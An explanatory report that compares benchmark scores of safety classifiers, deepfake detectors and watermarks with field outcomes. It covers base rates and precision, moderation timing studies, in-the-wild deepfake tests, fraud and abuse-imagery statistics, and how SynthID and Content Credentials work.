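# Do safety classifiers, detectors and watermarks reduce harm? Benchmark results compared with field outcomes

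## What a benchmark score measures and what harm reduction requires

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content, requests or accounts as harmful or harmless. Social media companies run classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on the messages people send to chatbots and on the replies. Detectors work in much the same way, but they identify whether a photo, a voice or an essay came from an AI system or, in medicine, whether a scan shows disease. Watermarks are signals that AI systems add to material as they generate it, so that software can detect it more easily later.

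Developers judge these tools mostly by benchmarks, which are sets of examples with known correct labels. They run the tool on the examples and count the errors. The people who pay for the tools, or who write laws requiring them, want fewer fraud victims or fewer suicides, for example. A tool can do very well on a benchmark and barely reduce either, mostly for reasons of simple arithmetic.

### How a classifier is built and tested

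Work on a classifier starts with a written policy on what counts as harmful, which human annotators then apply to thousands of examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this process at OpenAI. The team chose five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), wrote detailed labelling instructions, and met regularly to discuss edge cases. Harmful examples were so rare in real traffic that labelling random messages would have wasted most of the annotators' time. Instead, an early version of the model scored a large random batch, and annotators labelled a mix of random messages, messages with high scores, and messages with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times more harmful examples in the rare categories than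 random sampling.

The finished model gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1. Its operator picks a threshold, and the model flags whatever scores above it. Some systems use more than one threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that had two. The system hid comments that scored above the lower threshold. It deleted those that scored above the higher one and warned the people who posted them. An operator choosing a threshold is deciding which errors to tolerate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two ways to set it. One looks for the best overall balance between catching harmful items and passing harmless ones. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them, however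 many harmless items it flags.

At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Another common measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

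AUC measures only ranking, and a good ranking does not guarantee good decisions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models, which are classifiers that screen chatbot traffic. Qwen3Guard had the best average on a ranking measure similar to AUC, but it did worse than another model on two widely used sets of prompts once thresholds had turned the scores into yes-or-no decisions.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead even more. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a classifier reached 85% accuracy on content safety while flagging 54% of the safe examples. This was possible only because roughly three quarters of the examples were harmful, so flagging nearly everything would still be right most of the time.

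### Precision and the base rate

The person who has to act on a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This likelihood is called precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful before filtering.

Call the base rate b, recall R and the false positive rate F. Out of N items, b × N are harmful, and the classifier flags R × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N are harmless, and it flags F × (1 − b) × N of those. N cancels, which leaves:

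precision = (R × b) ÷ (R × b + F × (1 − b))

A classifier with excellent benchmark scores can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. If a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million messages, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it will flag 95 of the 100 harmful messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to read more than a hundred flagged messages to find each harmful one.

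The base rate in this example is plausible. Of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% (about 4 in 10,000) involved self-harm and 0.017% (about 2 in 10,000) involved hateful threats.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranged the same formula to find how accurate a tool must be for at least half its flags to be right. Its likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, must be at least (1 − b) ÷ b, where b is the base rate. That minimum is 99 when the base rate is 1%, and 9,999 when it is 1 in 10,000. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 95. To reach 9,999 without losing recall, it would have to flag no more than about one in every 10,500 harmless messages. Pollanen was writing about scores that US courts use to predict violent crime by defendants awaiting trial, but nothing in the derivation is specific to courts.

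Benchmarks hide the problem because they are filled with harmful examples, which is sensible for measuring recall but poor for measuring precision. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had a recall of 73.6%, a false positive rate of 4.8% and a precision of 99.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 13% if 1% of prompts were harmful, and to about 0.15% if 1 in 10,000 were. These recalculated figures are probably too low, because the team deliberately picked many harmless prompts that resemble violations, and ordinary traffic is easier. But 600 harmless prompts are too few to settle the matter. Even if a model flagged none of them, its true false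 positive rate could still be around 0.5%, which is about fifty times too high for the rare harms in the example.

Researchers rarely check this effect against real data, because they would need to know the truth about every flagged item. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to check it in finance. They ran a detector of sudden price moves over US stock futures to find the times of official economic announcements, then compared its output with the official calendars. None of its detections were false on a list of dates that were all genuine announcements, 9% were false on a list where 82% were genuine, and 82% were false on a list where about a tenth were genuine. Precision on the third list was therefore 18%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted, whereas someone who had validated the detector on the first two lists would have expected about 95%.

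The base rate can also change which of two tools is more useful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector for AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. When 1% of images are synthetic, it puts precision at 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble, because the ensemble raises over nine times as many false alarms. AUC does not reflect this effect because it does not depend on the base rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly criticizes chatbot tests for rarely weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request.

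A tool with low precision can still be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that many false alarms may be acceptable when each one prompts a callback before a large bank transfer, but not when each one blocks a routine call. Similarly, showing a helpline number to a hundred people who do not need it does little harm, but banning a hundred accounts to catch one offender is hard to defend. Where people must review each flag, low precision also creates a queue that takes time to clear.

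### From a flag to a harm avoided

Between a test score and a harm avoided there are several steps, and a rough estimate multiplies them together:

share of harmful attempts prevented = coverage × recall in use × share of flags acted on in time × share of blocked attempts that do not reappear elsewhere

Coverage is the share of the relevant harmful activity that passes through the tool. Recall in use is recall on live traffic, which may differ from recall on the benchmark. The third factor is the share of correct flags that lead to action before the damage is done. The fourth accounts for displacement, which happens when a blocked person succeeds through another tool, account or channel.

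Suppose the values are 30%, 95%, 50% and 80%, which are invented but not outlandish. The tool then prevents 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 11.4% of attempts. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would increase that to 11.9%, and perfect recall would give 12%. Doubling coverage to 60% with the original classifier would give 22.8%. A benchmark measures one of the four factors, and for a mature tool it is often the one with the least room to improve.

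Where a tool is deployed limits its coverage. However good it is, a classifier on one company's chatbot cannot check requests sent to a rival's chatbot or to an open model that someone runs on a home computer.

Recall in use tends to be lower than the benchmark figure. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where messages were much longer and often contained worked examples for the chatbot to imitate. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give two common reasons why deployed safety classifiers fail. Traffic changes after launch, and a classifier applies the policy it learned in training, which may not be the policy of the company using it. A 2025 conference talk by practitioners, *Beyond Benchmarks*, attributed the difficulty of online safety to a "long tail of special cases" that standard tests miss.

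There is better evidence on timing, most of it from social media. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how long illegal content stayed up before removal in 2024, using records that platforms must file with the European Union. The expected delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube. The paper also simulates the spread of posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, the views and reach of illegal content fell by roughly 95% or more compared with no removal. When it took a day on average, they fell by only about 60%. The delays may not be typical, because platforms label fewer than 1% of their removals as illegal content (the rest break the platform's own rules), and the 60% comes from a model. *Measurement and Metrics for Content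 Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) uses observed posts by news providers on Facebook and estimates that removals prevented only 24–30% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have drawn.

Displacement is the hardest factor to estimate, and it varies widely. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reviews what happened after the discussion site Reddit closed some of its forums. When Reddit banned two hateful forums in 2015, many members left, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. But followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory moved to a smaller site called Voat and later to another called Poal. Bans may also lead a few people to seek support for leaving a movement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that after Reddit banned a misogynist forum, r/Braincels, 46 more of its users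 than expected joined in a forum for people trying to leave such movements. The number is small, but it rules out the assumption that everyone a platform blocks continues the same behavior elsewhere.

Multiplying the four averages gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, meaning that attempts which pass one step are as likely as others to pass the next. In practice they are probably not. In a hypothetical case, half of all attempts come from casual offenders and half from determined ones. Half of the casual attempts go through the tool, but only 10% of the determined ones do, so the average is still 30%. After a block, 95% of casual offenders give up, compared with 65% of determined ones, so the average is still 80%. With the other two factors unchanged, the tool prevents 22.6% of casual attempts and 3.1% of determined ones. Overall that is 12.8%, slightly better than the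 simple product. But if the determined offenders cause 90% of the damage, the tool prevents only about 5% of the damage, less than half the simple product.

The product also omits the harm a tool causes through false alarms. It does not count the attempts that people never make because they expect to be blocked, and this deterrence could make a tool more useful than the product implies. The formula is therefore a crude forecast, and is best used to find the weakest factor in a particular deployment.

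### External and consequential validity

Ho and colleagues, who write about deepfakes in video and voice calls, describe two gaps between score and outcome. One concerns external validity, which is whether test performance carries over to the conditions of use. For a deepfake detector, those conditions include new generation software, compressed video and different calling apps. In experimental science, the term has long referred to whether a finding holds for other people, settings and treatments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that external validity is an especially pressing issue for AI, because systems change quickly and study conditions are often far from real use.

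Ho and colleagues use "consequential validity" to mean whether correct detection leads to prevention. A detector can correctly identify a fake caller and still fail to prevent harm if the warning comes after the victim has sent the money or if the victim ignores it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term more broadly to mean the real-world effects of how people interpret and use a test. The narrower sense is the useful one for judging safety tools.

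The two gaps correspond roughly to the terms of the product. External validity concerns recall and the false positive rate in use. Consequential validity concerns what happens after a correct flag, which includes timing and, by extension, displacement. Coverage fits under neither, since a tool may handle every case it receives correctly and still receive few cases. More realistic test data can narrow the external gap, but no test data can close the consequential one, because the missing information is about how people behave after the flag.

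### Activity counts, exposure and field outcomes

Once a tool is running, organisations publish three quite different sorts of figure about it, and readers often treat them as interchangeable.

Activity counts record what the tool or its operators did. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. Such counts are easy to produce but hard to interpret, because a rise may mean more abuse, a more sensitive classifier or a stricter policy. In the earlier example of a million messages, suppose the number of harmful messages doubled from 100 to 200. Flags would rise from 10,094 to 10,188, less than 1%, because nearly all of them are false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, warns that a flag rate near zero also reveals almost nothing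 about how common problems are when the check misses most of them.

Exposure measures how often people come across harmful content. The best-known measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all content views on a platform that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compares it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company samples views and has people label the content, so a post's chance of entering the sample rises in proportion to its views. Prevalence improves on counting removals because it includes content that the classifier missed or caught too late, but it still doesn't measure harm. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), then Facebook's head of analytics, defined total impact as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, and conceded that the company could count views but had no way to quantify their impact.

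A field outcome is the rate of the harm itself among the people exposed to it, measured in money lost, injuries or victims. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) provides some of the kind of data needed to calculate such a rate. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These figures are much closer to what people care about, but they cover only victims who complained, and there are no earlier figures for comparison because 2025 was the first year in which the FBI counted such scams separately. Activity counts and exposure are surrogate measures, which stand in for the harm because they are easier to obtain.

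All three kinds of figures need to be compared with what would have happened without the tool. Scam losses can rise even when a detector works well, if criminals make many more attempts. Prevalence can fall because an election ended or because the worst users moved to another site. Even a count of blocked attacks has this problem, since some of those attacks would have failed anyway. Ho and colleagues therefore want trials to include a group with no defence. But platforms are reluctant to leave threats online for an experiment, so researchers look for substitutes. Laura Edelson, lead author of the Facebook engagement study, told Northeastern University (2025) that moderation there has little effect on users "because it happens too late". Her conclusion depends on the accuracy of a model that predicts how much attention each removed post would have received had it stayed up.

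Thresholds offer another substitute. A comment that scores just above the line for deletion is almost the same as one that scores just below it, yet the system usually deletes the first and leaves the second up or hides it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this nearly accidental difference in treatment to compare the two groups across 412 million Facebook comments. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the people who wrote the deleted comments, and also by others in the same thread if it had 20 comments or fewer. Hiding comments had no clear effect. This is about as clean a comparison as anyone has made on a live platform, but it has two limits. The results apply only to comments near the threshold, which excludes the most vicious ones. The study also measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which is itself an activity count, and it did not measure threats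 carried out offline.

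## Deepfake detectors, fraud and sexual imagery

A deepfake is a picture, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to seem real. Fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate company directors and relatives, and teenagers have made sexual deepfakes of their classmates. Researchers have been publishing detectors since about 2017, and many reach an AUC close to 1 on datasets their developers chose but do far worse on deepfakes circulating online. Even a much better detector would not prevent all of the harm, because fraud victims often send money before anyone checks the video, and a sexual image can hurt its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake.

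### What detectors look for

Image generators leave faint patterns in their output. Many build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a smaller grid of values, which produces regular ripples in the fine detail. Face-swapping software leaves other traces, such as a seam around the pasted face or waxy skin. Detectors learn to recognize these traces from labelled examples. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, explain that each family of generators has its own statistical fingerprint, so a detector trained on one may not recognize another. An old detector can therefore miss images from a new generator even when nobody is trying to evade it.

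Compression can also remove the traces that detectors look for, because image and video formats save space by discarding fine detail, where many of those traces are. Social media platforms shrink and recompress almost everything that users upload, and phone networks do something similar to voices. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, compared the frequency patterns of political deepfakes from social media with those of laboratory fakes and found clear differences. The real pictures also differed, since laboratory datasets take theirs from celebrity portraits and high-resolution photo collections, whereas about 87% of the social media images had a fairly low resolution of 720p or 480p.

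Differences in compression can inflate benchmark scores. If a dataset's real and fake pictures were compressed differently, a detector can score well by learning to recognize the compression, which doesn't help once a platform has recompressed every picture the same way.

### Tests on deepfakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of detectors on media that circulated online. The team ran TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. It collected these submissions, plus posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers searched for each item's original source, looked for signs of AI, and discarded items whose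 authenticity they could not determine.

The team then ran well-known open-source detectors on the collection without retraining them. AUC was lower than on the datasets in the detectors' original papers, by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. (The video scores listed in the paper imply a fall of about 41%, while the audio and image scores match the stated averages.) These percentages understate the decline because an AUC of 0.5 is chance, so a detector that drops by 50%, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake. Of the nine single-medium detectors, the best scored 0.63 and the rest between 0.43 and 0.58.

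Commercial tools did considerably better. Among 22 models from seven companies, the most accurate were right on 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. Chandra and colleagues put the accuracy of human forensic analysts higher, at 90% or more, but they did not test any analysts. They inferred the figure from a second check of about a tenth of the labels, in which the head of the labelling team disagreed with colleagues on 7% to 9% of items. Labellers who follow the same manual can make the same mistakes, so their agreement may overstate their accuracy. The commercial tools' audio score is also somewhat inflated, because when labellers could not trace a recording's source, they marked it as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

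Some of the errors suggest easy ways to evade detection. Adding background music, which people who make deepfakes often do anyway, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18% and raised the rate of missed fakes by 26%. Video detectors did about 31% worse when only some of the faces on screen were fake.

The collection is harder to classify than ordinary traffic because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. This makes it a reasonable test of a tool for journalists, but a poor basis for estimating how a detector would perform on everything users upload to a platform, where most items are genuine and many fakes are obvious.

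Lin and colleagues used a narrower collection of 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about US politics, all verified by the media or fact-checkers. None of the twelve academic detectors they tested reached an AUC of 75% on either images or videos. Three detectors from a US defence research programme did worse, and two of them tended to give real images higher "fake" scores than fake ones. The best commercial tool classified 93.5% of images correctly. The most accurate of three commercial tools for video classified 77% of videos correctly, less than the 81.5% that would result from labelling every video fake.

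| Material | Test | Best academic or open-source AUC | Best commercial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Audio from 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Video from 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Political images, 2018–2025 | Lin and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Political videos, 2018–2025 | Lin and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.78 |

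### How much of the fall was poor tuning

Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. Audio and video detectors improved a great deal, but image detectors barely did, and the simplest of them labelled every image fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used the same simple design, a standard vision model with one extra layer on top, but retrained the whole model instead of only the last layer. It also searched more carefully for a good learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial tool and 61% for calling every image fake.

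The poor result after retraining was therefore largely due to tuning. But the reply does not change the poor results of the detectors as their developers released them. The retuned model had learned from 1,161 images from the same collection it was tested on, with the same sources, year and labellers, while the companies had seen none of it. A platform trying to detect fakes from next year's generators has no such sample to train on. Chandra and colleagues had suggested that the commercial detectors' lead might come mainly from better training data, and the reply supports this.

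Castaneda and colleagues also report that their best model could catch more than 30% of the fakes with no false alarms. However, the test set held only about 300 real images, so the actual false positive rate at that threshold could still be around 1%. They also chose the threshold after seeing the test results, whereas anyone using the detector would have to choose it beforehand.

More recent results suggest that old training data is still a problem. In *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), several known detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard dataset from 2019, scored AUCs of roughly 0.66 to 0.73 on newer forgery methods. The paper attributes these scores to the simplicity of the old dataset, which large models can memorize too easily.

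One response is to retrain detectors continually. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a system at their company, BitMind, in which some participants compete to make convincing fakes and others compete to detect them. On a fixed set of media from newer generators, the detector's AUC rose over successive versions from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The April 2026 version scored 0.915 on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial results from 2024.

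The company tested its own product, but it also published an unflattering figure. With the threshold set so that the detector flags 1% of real videos, it catches only 24% of fakes. If one video in a thousand were fake, about 2.3% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Anyone who deploys a detector must pick a threshold before knowing which items are fake. Audio research usually skips this step. The standard measure, the equal error rate, uses the threshold at which a detector accepts fakes and rejects real recordings at the same rate, and researchers find that threshold using the test set's labels.

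*Reality Check*, by Schäfer and Steinebach, tested five detectors with thresholds chosen in several ways, including some that don't require knowing which test recordings are fake. It scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall. On a 2022 collection of celebrity recordings from social media, the best detector scored 91.35% with the ideal threshold, 77.56% with a threshold carried over from the laboratory dataset, and 64.65% with a cut-off at 50% probability. Another way of choosing the threshold on the laboratory data gave 88.05%, so much of the loss was avoidable, but an operator would not have known beforehand which method to trust.

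The detectors failed on newer recordings, mostly from Instagram. The best score with a threshold fixed in advance was 53%, compared with about 49% for a coin toss. When three of the detectors analysed whole recordings with the 50% cut-off, they labelled every recording genuine. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the scores they gave real and fake recordings overlapped almost completely.

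VendorBench-100, from July 2026, found the threshold problem in commercial products. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 real images, which they chose to be difficult. The systems were five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that can analyse images, and 24 open-source detectors. Hive's service had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 30% of the fakes at its default threshold. TruthScan had an AUC of 0.92 and caught 35%. Neither raised any false alarms, and a lower threshold would probably have caught many more fakes with few false alarms. Customers without their own labelled examples cannot easily find that threshold.

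Other systems made the opposite error. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, classified 71% of the images correctly but flagged all 21 real ones as fake. The best performer, a service called Neural Defend, caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged three of the 21 real images (14%). With so few real images, that false-positive rate is imprecise.

A tool's ranking also depends heavily on the images. Hive caught about 82% of the fake political images that Lin and colleagues gave it in September 2025, compared with 30% in VendorBench-100. The tool may have changed between the tests, but the difference in images is a likelier explanation, since most of those in VendorBench-100 were at most 256 pixels on their longer side.

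### Research effort and recorded harm

All these tests measure whether a detector can recognize a fake. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, asks whether researchers have studied the fakes that do the most damage. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 276 (71%) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures, and 111 dealt with synthetic voices, nearly all in prerecorded audio. One dealt with sexual images of private individuals, one with fakes spread through messaging apps, and none with live calls.

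Raza argues that most of the recorded harm is in the neglected categories of sexual imagery that people make of others they know and fraud with cloned voices. The large political deepfake that many people feared for the 2024 elections did not appear. There were deepfake incidents, but Raza found no documented case in which a fake video decided a result.

The paper gives several reasons for the mismatch. Researchers get published more easily if they use established datasets, which contain faces of celebrities and actors. Sexual images of private people are hard to share for research, and the law forbids collecting abuse images of children. Political fakes also get far more press coverage per incident, which attracts funding.

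The 71% is approximate, because a program sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked its work against a hand-labelled sample. Raza calculates that in the worst case the share would fall to about half. The search also found few papers from computer security conferences, where work on live fraud may be more common. The "public figure" label covers any paper whose main test was a standard face-swap dataset, including datasets of paid actors. A detector trained on actors' faces might also work on a classmate's face, but Raza found no paper that had tested this.

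### Checking the fraud figures

According to news reports, the FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, when the losses came to $893 million. Losses from all reported internet crime exceeded $20 billion that year, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, so the AI-related share was a little over 4%. These figures do not support Raza's claims that the FBI has documented losses "in the billions" from fraud with synthetic media and that counts of such complaints go back to 2022.

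The breakdown of losses does not fit Raza's account either. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts $632 million of the AI-related losses, about 71%, in investment scams. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for a little over $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* puts losses from calls in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble at just over $5 million, which is about 0.6% of the AI-related total.

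This weakens part of Raza's argument, because some investment scams use fake videos of well-known people. KTVU lists such videos among the methods the FBI describes. Research on public figures' faces could therefore be relevant to the largest category of recorded loss, even though the research was meant for elections. The published breakdown does not show how many of the investment scams involved a fake video, and many may have involved only text or fake profiles.

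All of these figures depend on what victims write. The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Someone fooled by a cloned voice may never find out, and so will not mention AI in the complaint. Another victim may wrongly blame AI, or mention it because the fake investment was an "AI trading" scheme. The FBI thinks its total may be too low. Now that AI has its own section in the report and gets press coverage, more victims will probably think to mention it. Part of any rise in 2026 would then come from better reporting, and a bank that introduced a detector that year could see AI-related complaints go up even if the detector worked.

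### Checking the abuse-imagery figures

Raza relies on data about sexual images of children from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that takes reports of such material and works to have it removed. Its analysts assessed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

The IWF counts only the videos its analysts examine, so the number depends on how many people report material, where analysts look and how much time they have. The count started very low, so finding one busy forum could add hundreds of videos and multiply it many times over. A single offender with a good video generator can also make many videos of the same child, so the number of victims may not have risen at the same rate. The count also misses some material, because the IWF sees little of what circulates in encrypted chats and, as fakes become more realistic, analysts may mistake some for recordings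 of real abuse. The growth is probably real, since only an extraordinary change in searching could produce the whole increase, but the 260-fold figure is not a reliable measure of how much more abuse occurred.

South Korea is a smaller example of the same difficulty. In 2024, pupils at hundreds of schools found that people were sharing sexual deepfakes of them in group chats, mostly on encrypted apps. More than 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Raza writes of thousands of victims, while a news report that the paper cites gives the education ministry's count for the year as 799 students and 31 teachers. The two numbers may cover different groups or periods, and neither includes victims who told nobody.

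Better detection would do little for many of these victims. A detector determines whether an image is AI-made, but the pupils who shared the images often knew that already, and the images were humiliating whether or not anyone was deceived. The useful steps are to stop people from making such images, stop the images from spreading and help victims get them removed. StopNCII.org, a service for victims of intimate-image abuse, tries to limit the spread by creating a digital fingerprint of an image, which participating platforms can use to find copies. This works equally well for real and synthetic images, but only after someone has identified the image, and only on those platforms.

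Restricting an image generator acts earlier than detecting its output. If a company prevents its image editor from undressing people in photographs, the restriction covers every request to that editor, and nobody has to recognize the images afterwards. However, some users will switch to another editor. If the restriction took effect suddenly on a known date, researchers could compare the number of new images before and after it. To learn whether there were fewer victims, they would also need counts from other generators, since a fall on one service could mean that users had moved to another.

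### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, news broke that a finance employee at Arup, an engineering firm, had transferred $25 million after a video call. The other people on the call, who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, were all deepfakes.

A detector could have prevented this only by acting during the call, or at least before the bank completed the payment. Analysing a recording a day later would have helped investigators but not the company. The detector would have had to analyse live, compressed video inside the video-call software or on the employee's computer, and warn the employee convincingly enough that they would disregard what looked like an instruction from several senior colleagues.

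Speed is probably not the main obstacle in a case like this. The commercial services in VendorBench-100 took between 0.2 and 22 seconds per image, so even the slowest could have checked a face many times in a half-hour meeting. But repeated checking would also produce false alarms. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checked each face every ten seconds for half an hour, it would make 180 checks per person and raise an average of 1.8 false alarms for each genuine participant. A poor webcam might set off dozens of alarms while most people set off none, but employees would still soon learn to ignore the warnings. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before warning anyone, which would reduce false warnings but let more fakes through.

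Nobody knows how well current detectors would work under live conditions, because the standard datasets do not test this. Raza examined 13 widely used benchmarks, and none did. When a paper reports that its detector runs in real time, it usually means that the detector processed a stored clip quickly.

The fraudsters could also have succeeded without the video. According to the FBI, business email compromise cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, and only about 1% of that was AI-related. Even if many victims didn't notice the AI, much of this fraud evidently succeeds with ordinary emails. Requiring a phone call to the supposed sender, on a known number, before any large transfer would guard against fraud with or without AI, and nobody would have to recognize a fake. Provenance labels, which record where a file came from, would not have helped much here either, since a video call is a live stream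 and most genuine calls carry no such label.

The case is also a poor guide to fraud in general, because it became famous for the size of the loss. Attempts that failed because an employee grew suspicious or a bank held the payment rarely make the news, and without a count of them, no one can calculate how often such calls succeed, with or without a detector.

### Whether detection has reduced harm

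None of the detector evaluations described above linked using a detector to lower losses or fewer victims. They measured how well the tools sorted images, videos and recordings, but did not compare people or companies that had a detector with similar ones that had none.

Raza rejects the strongest claim one could make for the field, that political deepfakes did little damage in 2024 because researchers had prepared for them. The paper gives three reasons. First, people caught the known fakes. Social media users and journalists identified a video that "revived" the late Indonesian president Suharto, fact-checkers flagged a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, and reporters and law enforcement traced a robocall with Joe Biden's cloned voice. Second, the platforms' own reports for 2024 do not describe detectors running on enough material to protect several national elections.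 Third, there is no published record of a detector suppressing a fake that would otherwise have done serious damage.

The first ground is weaker than it seems. If a detector had blocked a fake before anyone saw it, journalists would have had no incident to report, so a list of known incidents will always overstate the importance of human checking. The other two grounds are stronger, but they show only that the evidence is missing. Companies may well have it. A bank that screens calls with a voice detector knows which calls it flagged, which payments it stopped and how much its customers lost, and Raza acknowledges that industry may run tests that it never publishes.

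## Watermarks and labels on AI-generated images and video

A watermark is added deliberately, so software that knows its pattern can find it much more reliably than deepfake detectors can find the accidental traces they look for. In Google's own tests, its watermark survived almost every ordinary edit. But an invisible watermark only protects viewers if someone checks for it and tells them, which social media platforms often fail to do. When the publication Indicator posted 105 AI-generated images on Instagram in March 2026, the platform labelled 15 of them.

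### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID is Google's family of invisible watermarks for images, video, audio and text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder alters the pixels of a finished image too slightly for people to notice. The decoder scores any image for how likely it is to contain the watermark.

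Google trains the two together. The encoder marks a picture, a program crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise edits it, and the decoder has to tell the result from an unmarked picture that went through the same kind of edit. In simplified form, the training goal is:

minimize the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit. The penalty ℓ is large when the decoder is wrong, d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the engineers will accept. A larger ε makes the watermark more robust to edits, but people may start to see it.

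After training, the engineers run the decoder on unmarked pictures and choose a threshold that gives an acceptably low false positive rate. The watermark can also carry a short message, called the payload. In the version Google offers to partner companies, the payload is 136 bits, enough to identify the company or AI model that made the picture.

Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, including future ones. The drawback is that Google cannot repair a weak watermark on a picture already in circulation, although it can improve the decoder at any time.

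### Signed metadata

The other common method is to attach a signed record to the file. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard, and companies usually call the records Content Credentials. A record can show which tool made a picture and how it was edited afterwards. The tool uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature from the picture and the record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if either has changed since. Cameras can sign files too. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds Content Credentials to ordinary photographs, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*.

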